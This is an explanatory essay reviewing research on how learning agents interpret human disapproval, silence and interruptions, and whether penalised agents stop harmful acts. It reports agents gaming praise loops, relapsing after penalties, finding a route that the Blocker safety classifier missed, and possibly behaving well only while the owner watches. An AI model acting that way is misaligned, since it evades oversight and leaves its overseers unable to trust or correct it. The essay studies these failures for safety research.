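An owner's "no" usually means something like "that isn't what I wanted". A standard learner treats it as a penalty to weigh against rewards, and the owner has no particular reason to make the penalty large enough. If the penalty for a mild "no" is smaller than the reward the robot gains by taking the shortcut, the robot keeps crossing the flowerbed. The owner could fix this by shouting louder, if the program registers volume. But an owner who expects a clear message to work as well as a painful one may repeat the same mild "no", which leaves the penalty unchanged.

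Praise can cause the opposite problem by making the robot's total reward too high. The owner praises each step along the path to show that it leads towards a good delivery, but the program counts every praise as a separate gain, which is how reward cycles arise.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The teachers in these studies spent a short time with simple simulated learners, most were online participants, and they knew that no real garden was at risk. An owner looking at ruined tulips might punish more severely or watch the robot more closely. Ho and colleagues also did not test whether real dogs and children take feedback as a message, although they think it likely. They do not treat feedback as either an incentive or a message exclusively. A shock can signal "wrong" partly because it is unpleasant, and people may mix the two uses in ordinary teaching.

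In the dog experiments, teachers did get the reward-maximising learners to stay on the path, and in two of the three versions they did so about as well as teachers of action-signalling learners. Most of the failures came from misplaced praise, and the scolding largely worked. But the only reward these dogs could get from the garden was the teacher's feedback. The delivery robot also gets a task reward for crossing the flowerbed, and none of these experiments tested whether people's disapproval is strong enough to offset that reward.

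## How do learning algorithms interpret a person's disapproval?

When the delivery robot turns off the paved path onto the flowerbed, its trainer says "bad". The robot's software receives one negative signal, typically stored as −1, and has to use it to improve its rule for choosing actions. Researchers have tried at least five ways of interpreting this signal. Five robots, each built on a different interpretation, could learn different routes from the same feedback. Their routes would differ most if the trainer sometimes made mistakes, got tired or left.

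### A reward to add up

Cobot, the chat program in LambdaMOO, treated a punishment as a negative reward and learned to collect the highest total over time. Its software also passed part of each signal back to earlier actions. Q-learning, a simpler rule than Cobot's, shows the arithmetic. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, give its update as:

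Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[f + γV(s′)]

The feedback f is −1 for "bad". V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α sets how much one event changes the stored value.

Suppose the trainer greets each delivery at the front door with praise worth 3. The door is two steps away across the flowerbed and four steps away along the path. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that Cobot's discount factor, γ, was 0.7. With that value, turning onto the bed is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and taking the path is worth 0.7³ × 3, or about 1.03. Now the trainer says "bad", worth −1, as the robot turns onto the bed. If the learning rate, α, is 0.5, the new value is 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 2.1) = 1.6, so the robot will choose the bed again. Even if the trainer objects every time, the value only falls towards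 1.1, which is still more than the path is worth, because it includes the praise at the door.

If the trainer tires of objecting but keeps praising deliveries, the effect of the earlier objections fades. A program that counts silence as a reward of zero raises the value of crossing the bed from 1.6 to 1.85 after the trainer says nothing about one crossing, and eventually back to 2.1. The effect of a mistaken "bad" fades in the same way, provided that the robot tries the action again.

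Cobot ran a separate learning process for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. Only 36 of its trainers gave more than 20 signals, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to random. But one dedicated trainer, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback on 594 actions and strongly preferred "roll calls", a word game in which users join in with a phrase they agree with. The policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls when User M arrived and back when User M left. Combining policies in this way is a sensible way to please a group with different tastes, but it would be a poor way to discourage a harmful action, because the agent would stop avoiding what one person had punished as soon as that person left.

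### A judgement to predict

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) doesn't add rewards up. It trains a model, R̂(s, a), to predict how the trainer would judge each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. In a simple version, the model moves part of the way towards each new judgement h:

R̂(s, a) ← R̂(s, a) + α[h − R̂(s, a)]

Suppose the model predicts feedback of 0.3 for turning onto the bed and 0.2 for staying on the path, and the learning rate α is 0.2. After one "bad", scored as −1, the prediction for the bed falls to 0.3 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.3) = 0.04, and the robot takes the path. The calculation leaves out the praise the robot would get later at the door, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. The method therefore relies on the trainer to consider where each action leads before judging it.

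Shah and colleagues tested TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid, using feedback that reported only the immediate reward of each step. TAMER did badly, while Q-learning did well. A robot trained with TAMER may therefore keep heading for a flowerbed until the last moment if its owner objects only when the first tulip falls.

People also take time to react, so TAMER shares each judgement among several recent actions. Knox and Stone assumed a delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds in their grid-world experiments. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second takes about five actions in that window, and each would get a fifth of the disapproval.

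Knox and Stone prefer such a short-sighted agent for two main reasons. The next judgement is much easier to predict than a long-run total, and people give so much praise that the total is an unsafe target. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the remaining one gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers gave more praise than criticism even though the programs they were teaching could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris. An agent that looks ahead can keep collecting praise by repeating a loop of actions that earns more praise than criticism, as the virtual dogs in the garden could.

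Knox and Stone trained agents on models of 19 people's judgements in a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They varied the discount factor, γ, which sets how much future feedback counts. With γ at 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as the task allowed, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. The failing agents generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones. But the 19 people had been teaching a short-sighted agent, and they might have taught a far-sighted one differently.

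A second experiment removed that doubt by having 42 people teach a simulated robot live, with γ set at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot had to find water on a grid. Success fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 people gave feedback that let the robot gain net reward by repeating at least one loop. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group noticed that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and wrote that only the punishment key worked.

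Much of the trouble arose because reaching the goal ended the praise. Knox and Stone changed the program so that the robot went straight from the goal back to the start and could keep receiving praise. Far-sighted robots then did about as well as short-sighted ones, and some had learned more. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route just before the water, 9 of the 19 successful robots trained with γ at 0.99 found another route. No robot trained with γ below 0.9 did. A short-sighted robot has learned only how the trainer judges each move, so it has little to guide it when the usual move becomes impossible.

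The robots found a new route to something their trainers had praised, which is encouraging for teaching goals. It doesn't show that robots can learn about harms in the same way, because nobody tested whether they would recognise a new way of doing something their trainers had punished. The method may also be hard to extend to larger tasks, where a program can't keep recalculating the value of every state. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on states near the robot, it took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, instead of 93.

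A TAMER robot's response to its trainer's silence depends on a programming detail. In the original version, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the model changes only when the trainer gives a judgement, so the robot keeps following its last predictions. Knox and Stone's version updated the model at every step, so silence moved its predictions of both praise and blame towards zero. Even then, the robot would choose a path whose predicted praise had faded to 0 over a bed rated −0.5, and it would have no reason to go back and try the bed.

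Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) report in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that people in earlier TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. For their own study, they had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, train a character in a Mario game by pressing keys while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers then trained a network to predict the key presses from the faces, and in a simulation an agent could learn from those predictions alone. A frown might therefore replace some of the missing key presses, although the agents in the museum learned only from the keys.

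### An unreliable label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, start from the possibility that the trainer is wrong. Their algorithm, Advise, treats "good" and "bad" as labels that mark an action as right or wrong, and assumes that each label is correct with probability C. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, used a version with this formula:

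P(the action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Here Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that the action has received in that state. With no labels, the probability is 0.5. If C is 0.8, one "wrong" label lowers it to 0.20 and a second lowers it to about 0.06. A mistaken "wrong" label does limited damage because one "right" label cancels it.

If the agent is also learning from a task reward, it multiplies each action's probability based on that reward by its probability based on the labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose again that the shortcut over the bed has a return of 10 and the path a return of 7. With the settings that Cederborg and colleagues used to turn returns into choices, the robot would take the shortcut 88% of the time without any labels. With C at 0.8, one "bad" label reduces this to 75%, two to 46% and four to about 5%.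 If the owner doubles the reward for deliveries, the robot would take the shortcut 98% of the time without labels and 87% after two "bad" labels. A larger reward for the harmful action takes more labels to overcome, but labels accumulate, so a trainer who keeps objecting can outweigh it.

The count also stays the same after the trainer leaves, since basic Advise ignores silence. The method is vulnerable to a trainer who keeps making the same mistake, because its formula treats every label as independent evidence. Five objections to a harmless patch of weeds would leave the robot 99.9% sure that crossing it was wrong. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a situation once may well misjudge it again.

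Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of two arcade games, Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method by how much it improved on an agent without a teacher, as a share of the highest possible score. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while a method that added the same labels to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and got 80% of those right, Advise did worse than added reward in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17) but better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05). With poorer feedback, some rival methods did worse than an agent without a teacher, while Advise did about as well as that agent or better. The designer has to estimate C, how often the teacher is right. When the teacher was right 80% of the time but the program was set to assume 55%, the advice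 made hardly any difference.

Cederborg and colleagues then replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Agents then learned the game with these labels, in runs of 1,000 games. On one board, the agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. On a harder board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

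People did no worse than the simulated teacher, though the researchers had expected them to. The simulated teacher knew only one way of winning and marked other good moves as wrong, while people accepted several. A teacher may therefore object just because the agent did something the teacher hadn't planned. If an owner objects to every route except the usual one, the labels won't distinguish a harmless detour from one through the tulips.

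### A comparison with the agent's habit

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that a trainer's verdict on an action can depend on what the agent usually does, whereas TAMER and Advise assume that it does not. In the experiment, people online were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking on green squares. In the first two rounds, some people saw the dog walk through the green, some saw it take a long detour and some saw it take the best permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that detour 9.8 on average if the dog had previously walked through the green, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

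MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value the agent can expect from its current habits, so the advantage is how much better or worse an action is than usual. Suppose the owner values driving through the middle of the flowerbed at 2, clipping one corner at 5 and taking the path at 7. If the robot usually drives through the middle, clipping the corner has an advantage of about +3 and the owner says "good". If it usually takes the path, clipping the corner has an advantage of about −2 and the owner says "bad". Advise would store the early "good" as permanent evidence that clipping the corner is right, although the owner only meant that it was less bad than driving through the middle.

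Dogs that had always taken the detour were doing no better or worse than usual, so their advantage was about zero. Yet people gave them an average score of −18.3, the lowest of the three, though not reliably lower than the −10.8. Trainers may compare an action both with what the agent usually does and with the best action they know.

The algorithm built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

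θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, and the last term is the direction in which changing them makes the action more likely. A "bad" moves them the opposite way. If the robot chooses between two routes, takes the bed 80% of the time and has a learning rate of 1, one "bad" lowers that to 73% and a second to 61%. When the trainer says nothing, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change. This suits trainers who tire, because they can stop praising good behaviour without weakening it. But COACH keeps no estimate of the trainer's reliability, so a mistaken "bad" counts in full until a later signal reverses it.

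MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer sent signals of +1, +4 or −1 from a game controller. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. This was a demonstration more than a controlled comparison, and the trainer, one of the researchers, knew how COACH worked.

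A robot experiment exposed a weakness in TAMER. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove off. The model had predicted a large reward for staying, so the small one lowered the prediction. The same happens with disapproval. If repeated strong disapproval has brought the prediction for an action down to −3, one mild "bad" of −1 raises it to −2.6, assuming a learning rate of 0.2. Under COACH, by contrast, every "bad" makes the action less likely.

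Shah and colleagues argue that COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer reports immediate rewards or marks actions as right or wrong, because COACH leaves out the discount factor. In their example, going left eventually earns a total reward of about 14, while going right earns 10 immediately. An agent that heavily discounts the future should go right, but COACH would go left. They prove that a corrected version, E-COACH, converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly not to the best policy.

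COACH first relied on hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with a neural network, so that an agent could learn from raw screen images. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, learned tasks in Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. It stores short stretches of behaviour that end in a "good" or "bad" and trains on them repeatedly to get more out of each signal. It adjusts for how likely the agent now is to repeat each action, but this can't turn an old "good" for clipping the corner into a "bad". Reusing feedback therefore brings back some of the problem that COACH was meant to avoid.

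### A strategy that gives silence a meaning

A dog trainer who hands out treats and never scolds is still telling the dog something by withholding a treat. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built this into a model of the trainer. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After an action that seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺, and after one that seems wrong, with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

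(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was right
εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if the action was wrong

Like the action-signalling learner, the agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the trainer wants. Suppose it initially assumes that crossing the flowerbed is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that trainers misjudge one action in ten. A trainer who usually responds in a given situation stays silent 10% of the time, and one who seldom responds stays silent 90%. The table gives the probability that crossing was right after one response.

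| The trainer's strategy | After "bad" | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Usually praises right actions, seldom scolds wrong ones | 10% | 18% |
| Usually praises right actions and scolds wrong ones | 10% | 50% |
| Seldom praises right actions, usually scolds wrong ones | 10% | 82% |

An explicit "bad" means the same whichever of the three strategies a trainer uses, but silence can mean criticism, approval or nothing, depending on the strategy. Loftin and colleagues studied 227 online training sessions. In 125 of them, people mostly praised right actions and let wrong ones pass. In 93 they usually responded to both, in 6 they mostly just punished, and in 3 they seldom praised or punished. Trainers who respond only to mistakes therefore seem to be rare, at least among people training virtual agents. Two algorithms, SABL and I-SABL, use the model. SABL takes the trainer's strategy as given, while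 I-SABL infers it during training. In user studies, both could learn from less feedback than programs that treated feedback as a number.

In the Pac-Man experiment, by contrast, volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and agents did better when Cederborg and colleagues counted that silence as approval. This held even when the researchers had told volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the Pac-Man in the videos already played much better than chance, so most unlabelled moves were reasonable. Labelling every move "good" therefore worked better than labelling every move "bad", whatever the volunteers thought. The result is weak evidence for how to interpret silence when an agent is still doing a lot of harm.

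An algorithm that treats silence as feedback can learn the wrong lesson if the trainer has left. Suppose a robot has learned that its owner seldom praises right actions but usually scolds wrong ones. After one "bad", it estimates a 10% probability that crossing the bed is right. The owner leaves for work, and the robot crosses the bed again. The silence raises the probability to 34%, and a second unseen crossing raises it to 70%. If the owner instead usually praises right actions and seldom scolds wrong ones, five silent trips along the path would leave the robot almost certain that the path is wrong. A program can avoid both mistakes if it is told when nobody is watching. The TurtleBot's controller, for example, let the trainer pause training. But the robot could also use this information to behave differently when it is alone.

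### Corrections that point somewhere

Recent work on robots has sought signals that are nearly as easy to give as "bad" but carry more information. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses relative feedback such as "more to the left", which tells the robot which way to change its action but not by how much. A neural network learns to predict these corrections and can then apply them in situations the trainer never saw. When the robot proposes an action, the network shifts it slightly, checks the result and repeats until the corrections become negligible.

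Schiavi and colleagues tested this on a simulated billiards table and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. In most experiments a program supplied the feedback, because the tests needed more than people could reasonably give. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut training time by about a third, and good-or-bad scores needed five times as many labels for the same gain. In navigation, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, and good-or-bad scores needed almost ten times as many. Showing the robot what to do took only 50 to 100 labels in navigation, but it requires someone who knows how to do the task. The researchers also trained a navigation policy with feedback from people and ran it on a real robot.

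How long a correction lasts depends on how the designer uses it. When Schiavi and colleagues used the network to guide early training, they switched it off after a set number of episodes and left the robot to learn from the task reward. If that reward favoured the shortcut, an owner's "more to the left" would keep the robot off the flowerbed only while the guidance lasted. They also used the network to adjust a robot that had already finished training, and in that case the corrections continued to apply.

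### The missing reason

The correction "more to the left" would steer the robot around the tulips without mentioning them. The five interpretations of "bad" also leave out the trainer's reason for objecting. Each treats the objection only as a lower return, a lower predicted rating or a lower probability of being right for an action in a particular situation. A robot that has learned from a "bad" may also spare the seedlings on the patio, but only if its software happens to represent driving into them as similar to driving over the tulip bed.

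## Does a penalised agent stop for good?

An agent that has learned to avoid a harmful action usually goes on learning other things, and this later training can undo the lesson. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, ran an early test of this with agents learning Atari video games. They wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that a human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Nothing in an Atari game is that serious, so they chose one outcome in each of three games to count as a catastrophe:

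- In Pong, the agent moves its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game.
- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

An overseer can prevent all three at the last moment without being any good at the game.

For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher sent the game a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to err on the side of blocking, and it replaced the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

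A comparison agent also began under human supervision, but afterwards it received only the penalty and nothing blocked its actions. In theory, the penalty was large enough to make a catastrophe a bad choice. It exceeded agents' best return for a whole game by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner. Space Invaders was a weaker test because the program limited every reward and penalty to 1 point.

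Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The penalised agents did much better than agents without oversight, but their rate of catastrophes did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games.

### Why the penalised agent relapsed

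The Pong agent chose its actions at random, with probabilities set by its policy, so some catastrophes could have happened by chance. To check, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent attempted a catastrophe after long training. They compared its usual random choices with always taking the most likely action, each with learning on and off. The table gives the attempts per game.

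| How the agent chose | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, following its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Bad luck does not fully explain the attempts. If it did, they would have stopped when the agent always took its most likely action, but with learning on they became more frequent. They became rarer only when the researchers switched learning off. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Switching learning off freezes the agent's current policy, so the result might have been worse at a different moment.

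The researchers blamed catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old examples as it trains on new ones. The agent tries the bad action, receives the penalty and becomes less likely to try it again. It then stops going near the bottom of the screen, so its new training examples no longer include the penalty. But the network uses the same internal numbers for every situation, so each update for other parts of the game also slightly changes its behaviour near the bottom. Nothing corrects this drift until the agent tries the bad action again and receives another penalty.

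*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this cycle. In its game Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The agent was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. It soon learned to turn back before the edge, but with more training it started moving uphill all the time. An agent that stored its values in a table would not have this problem, because each entry changes only when the agent tries that action. Larger penalties don't solve the problem, because a deep Q-network typically trains on a store of recent experience, and once the falls have dropped out of that store, their penalties no longer affect what it learns.

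The researchers' remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability F(s′) that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps of state s′. The program permanently stores the states that came before catastrophes, and half of the fear model's training examples come from this store. Whenever the agent updates the value of an action that leads to s′, the program subtracts λF(s′), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so the program subtracted 20 points when F(s′) was 50%. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

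The results in Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the agent scored more points and died fewer times with the fear model. In Seaquest, it scored more points but died about as many times, possibly because it gained more from taking risks than it lost in penalties. The method also needs some catastrophes to learn from, so it can prevent repeats but not the first catastrophe.

### Preventing an act, making it unprofitable and teaching that it is wrong

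A software fence that diverts the delivery robot from the flowerbed to the path prevents the damage. But the robot then gets the path's return of 7 whichever route it chooses, so it has no reason to stop choosing the flowerbed. If the owner adds a penalty for every attempt, choosing the flowerbed gives it a lower return than choosing the path. The robot could still learn to avoid the penalty without giving any weight to the tulips.

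Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, separated blocking from penalising. In their design, a person can change the action that reaches the world, the reward that comes back to the agent, or both. In one example, a grid with lava pits, the person does both. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the person keeps it on the same square and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that a person stopped it, so it might as well have bumped into a wall that carries a large penalty.

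They also tested blocking in a simplified version of Pong with a speed limit for the paddle, using a program in place of the person. After 400,000 actions, an agent that had only received penalties scored nearly as well as one that the program had also blocked. But its total return over training was about five times worse, because it was penalised for breaking the speed limit while learning it.

An agent with a perfect record under blocking may still have a harmful policy. Saunders and colleagues trained one Pong agent with rewards for entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, which counted as a catastrophe, and then put it under the Blocker. The agent caused no catastrophes, but without the Blocker it would probably have gone straight to the forbidden zone.

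Blocking also fails when the classifier doesn't recognise the harm. In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment can repeat the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, in a position that probably looked unlike the Blocker's training images. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training images and retrained it, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

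Neural networks forget useful skills, so an agent that had learned to give weight to the harm itself could also lose that lesson. Forgetting therefore doesn't show that an agent learned only to avoid a penalty.

### How long a person has to watch

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophes, and these become rarer as the agent learns to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time required as:

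C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, and multiplying them gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year, and they concluded that their method would not scale to more complex settings.

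Newer systems automate more of this work. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning program decides when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to return control. It learns alongside the robot, so unlike the fixed Blocker, it may adapt when the robot finds a new way to misbehave. People must still be ready to take over in an emergency.

### Robots that learn from interruptions

Recent work on robots often treats a person's decision to take over as feedback. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, gave a robot a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step, with no task reward. They argue that the takeover can be more informative than the correction that follows. When a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, for example, the car would do better to learn to avoid such situations than to copy the braking. On average, their method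 performed two to three times better than the best methods that copy the person's corrections. The method teaches the robot to avoid being interrupted, which prevents harm only if people interrupt when the robot is about to do harm.

People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than its last action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as those at other times. People tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while, so penalising the last step may punish a reasonable action. These tasks involved little danger, and someone guarding against injuries would probably step in sooner.

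Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore rewarded the correction instead of penalising the step before it. They had to keep this bonus from raising the value of the earlier steps, or the robot could learn to get into trouble to be rescued. When four people supervised simulated robots, the robots learned quickly with the new method but failed to learn in the time allowed with RLIF. The new method also improved a large pretrained robot model, which completed a bag-packing task in 50% of trials, compared with 0% for the best rival method.

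People are also inconsistent about when they interrupt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, so the same behaviour could be penalised on one occasion and not on another.

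Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also found that real-world robots often returned to bad situations even after repeated corrections. This looks like the relapses in Pong, but they attribute it to the learning program overestimating how well those situations would turn out. Their method discards the most optimistic estimates and chooses actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable. It used a penalty of 1 for the step before each takeover and a reward of 10 for success. On a simulated box-arranging task, the trained robot succeeded 94% of the time and broke no safety rules. So a penalised agent can reach zero violations in some tests, but this doesn't show that it would stay at zero through years of further training.

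### Forgetting in large pretrained models

The Pong agent started with no knowledge, whereas many robots now start from a large model pretrained on images, text and recorded robot movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares how well two such models and some smaller ones remember earlier tasks as they learn a series of simulated tasks. When training for each new task included 2% of the old data, the large models' success on earlier tasks fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points, and the small models' by 40 to 50. With no old data, the large models lost about 70 to 75 points on one set of tasks. A little retraining restored the lost skills, so the models had evidently kept some of what those skills required.

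Physical robots can also forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught a pretrained model five one-armed tasks in sequence. Its average score at the end was 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 when they trained a separate model on each task. Mixing in examples from earlier tasks raised the score to 97.2. Size and pretraining therefore help, but models still need to keep training on earlier tasks.

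These robots forgot skills, but language models can also lose restraint. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used RL to make language models safer and then trained them on school mathematics problems. The further this second stage moved a model from its starting point, the lower its safety scores fell, though larger models lost less. The researchers reduced the loss by changing the first stage so that it maximised

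−λ log(average of e^(−r/λ))

where r is the reward for an answer and a smaller λ gives low rewards more weight. For example, nine answers with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0 have an average of 0.9. With λ at 0.5, they count as only 0.75, while ten answers that each earn 0.9 still count as 0.9. Training therefore favours models that are consistently safe over models that are usually safe but occasionally fail badly.

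The type of later training also affects how much a model forgets. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that language models forgot less when they learned a new task through RL than when they learned to copy example answers. Two of their tests of forgetting measured safety. They traced the advantage to training on the model's own current answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage in language and robot models, and attributed it to RL's tendency to find solutions close to the original model. But the Pong agent also learned by RL from its own behaviour and still forgot. Pretraining and shorter training runs may explain some of the difference.

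None of these experiments repeats the Pong test with a large model, which would mean penalising one harmful act and continuing the same training long after the model has stopped doing it. They mostly study what happens when a model learns something new, and in that case the most dependable protection against forgetting is to keep old examples in the training data. For the delivery robot, that would mean keeping last year's recordings of the flowerbed together with the owner's objections. However, language models that train on too many safety examples start to refuse harmless requests, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025).

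## What does the agent learn to avoid: the harm or something that goes with it?

Old recordings can keep the delivery robot from forgetting a lesson, but they don't determine which rule it learned. Suppose every trip that got a "no" crossed the tulip bed while the owner was in the garden, and every other trip stayed on the path. At least four rules fit this record. The table shows what the robot would do under each rule in three new situations. The owner is watching in only the first two.

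| Rule | Empty soil on the way | Seedling trays on the way | Tulip bed, owner away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay off this bed | Crosses | Crushes them | Avoids |
| Stay off soil | Avoids | Crushes them | Avoids |
| Don't damage plants | Crosses | Avoids | Avoids |
| Stay off this bed while the owner is in the garden | Crosses | Crushes them | Crosses |

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features that occur together. The trips that received a "no" had four features in common: the bed, the soil, the damaged plants and the owner's presence. If the other trips had none of these, the robot could treat any one of the features, or any combination of them, as the sign of a bad trip. That makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible rules, and a fifth shared feature, such as red petals in the camera image, would raise the number to 31.

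New cases can eliminate most of them. If the robot crushes the seedlings and the owner says "no", this eliminates every rule that mentions the bed or the soil, because neither was involved. Three rules are left: avoid damaging plants, avoid the owner, and avoid damaging plants near the owner. If the robot then passes the owner once and the owner approves, that eliminates the second rule. But a spoken "no" can't show whether damage is also bad when nobody is around, because the owner has to be there to say it. Live disapproval therefore can't rule out an agent that behaves well only in front of a judge. To rule that out, the owner would also have to penalise damage discovered later, from the flattened stems or a camera recording.

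### Training favours the rule that is easiest to learn

The record fits more than one rule, but training still produces one particular policy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the two go together in training and the substitute is easier to learn. The substitute may be easier because it relies on simpler features, suits the network's built-in tendencies or provides feedback more often. When the delivery robot drives onto the bed, brown soil fills much of its camera image, while a broken stem takes up a few pixels. So "stay off brown ground" is probably easier to learn than "don't damage plants".

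Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, describes an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. All its training pictures of wolves had snow in them, and it learned to label any picture with a light background as a wolf. A well-trained classifier today could probably avoid this mistake because it would have enough pictures of both animals, but as Armstrong points out, that solves the problem by adding the unfamiliar cases to the training data.

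Langosco and colleagues ran the first reinforcement learning experiments to demonstrate what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned the reward. In the video game CoinRun, their agent had to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

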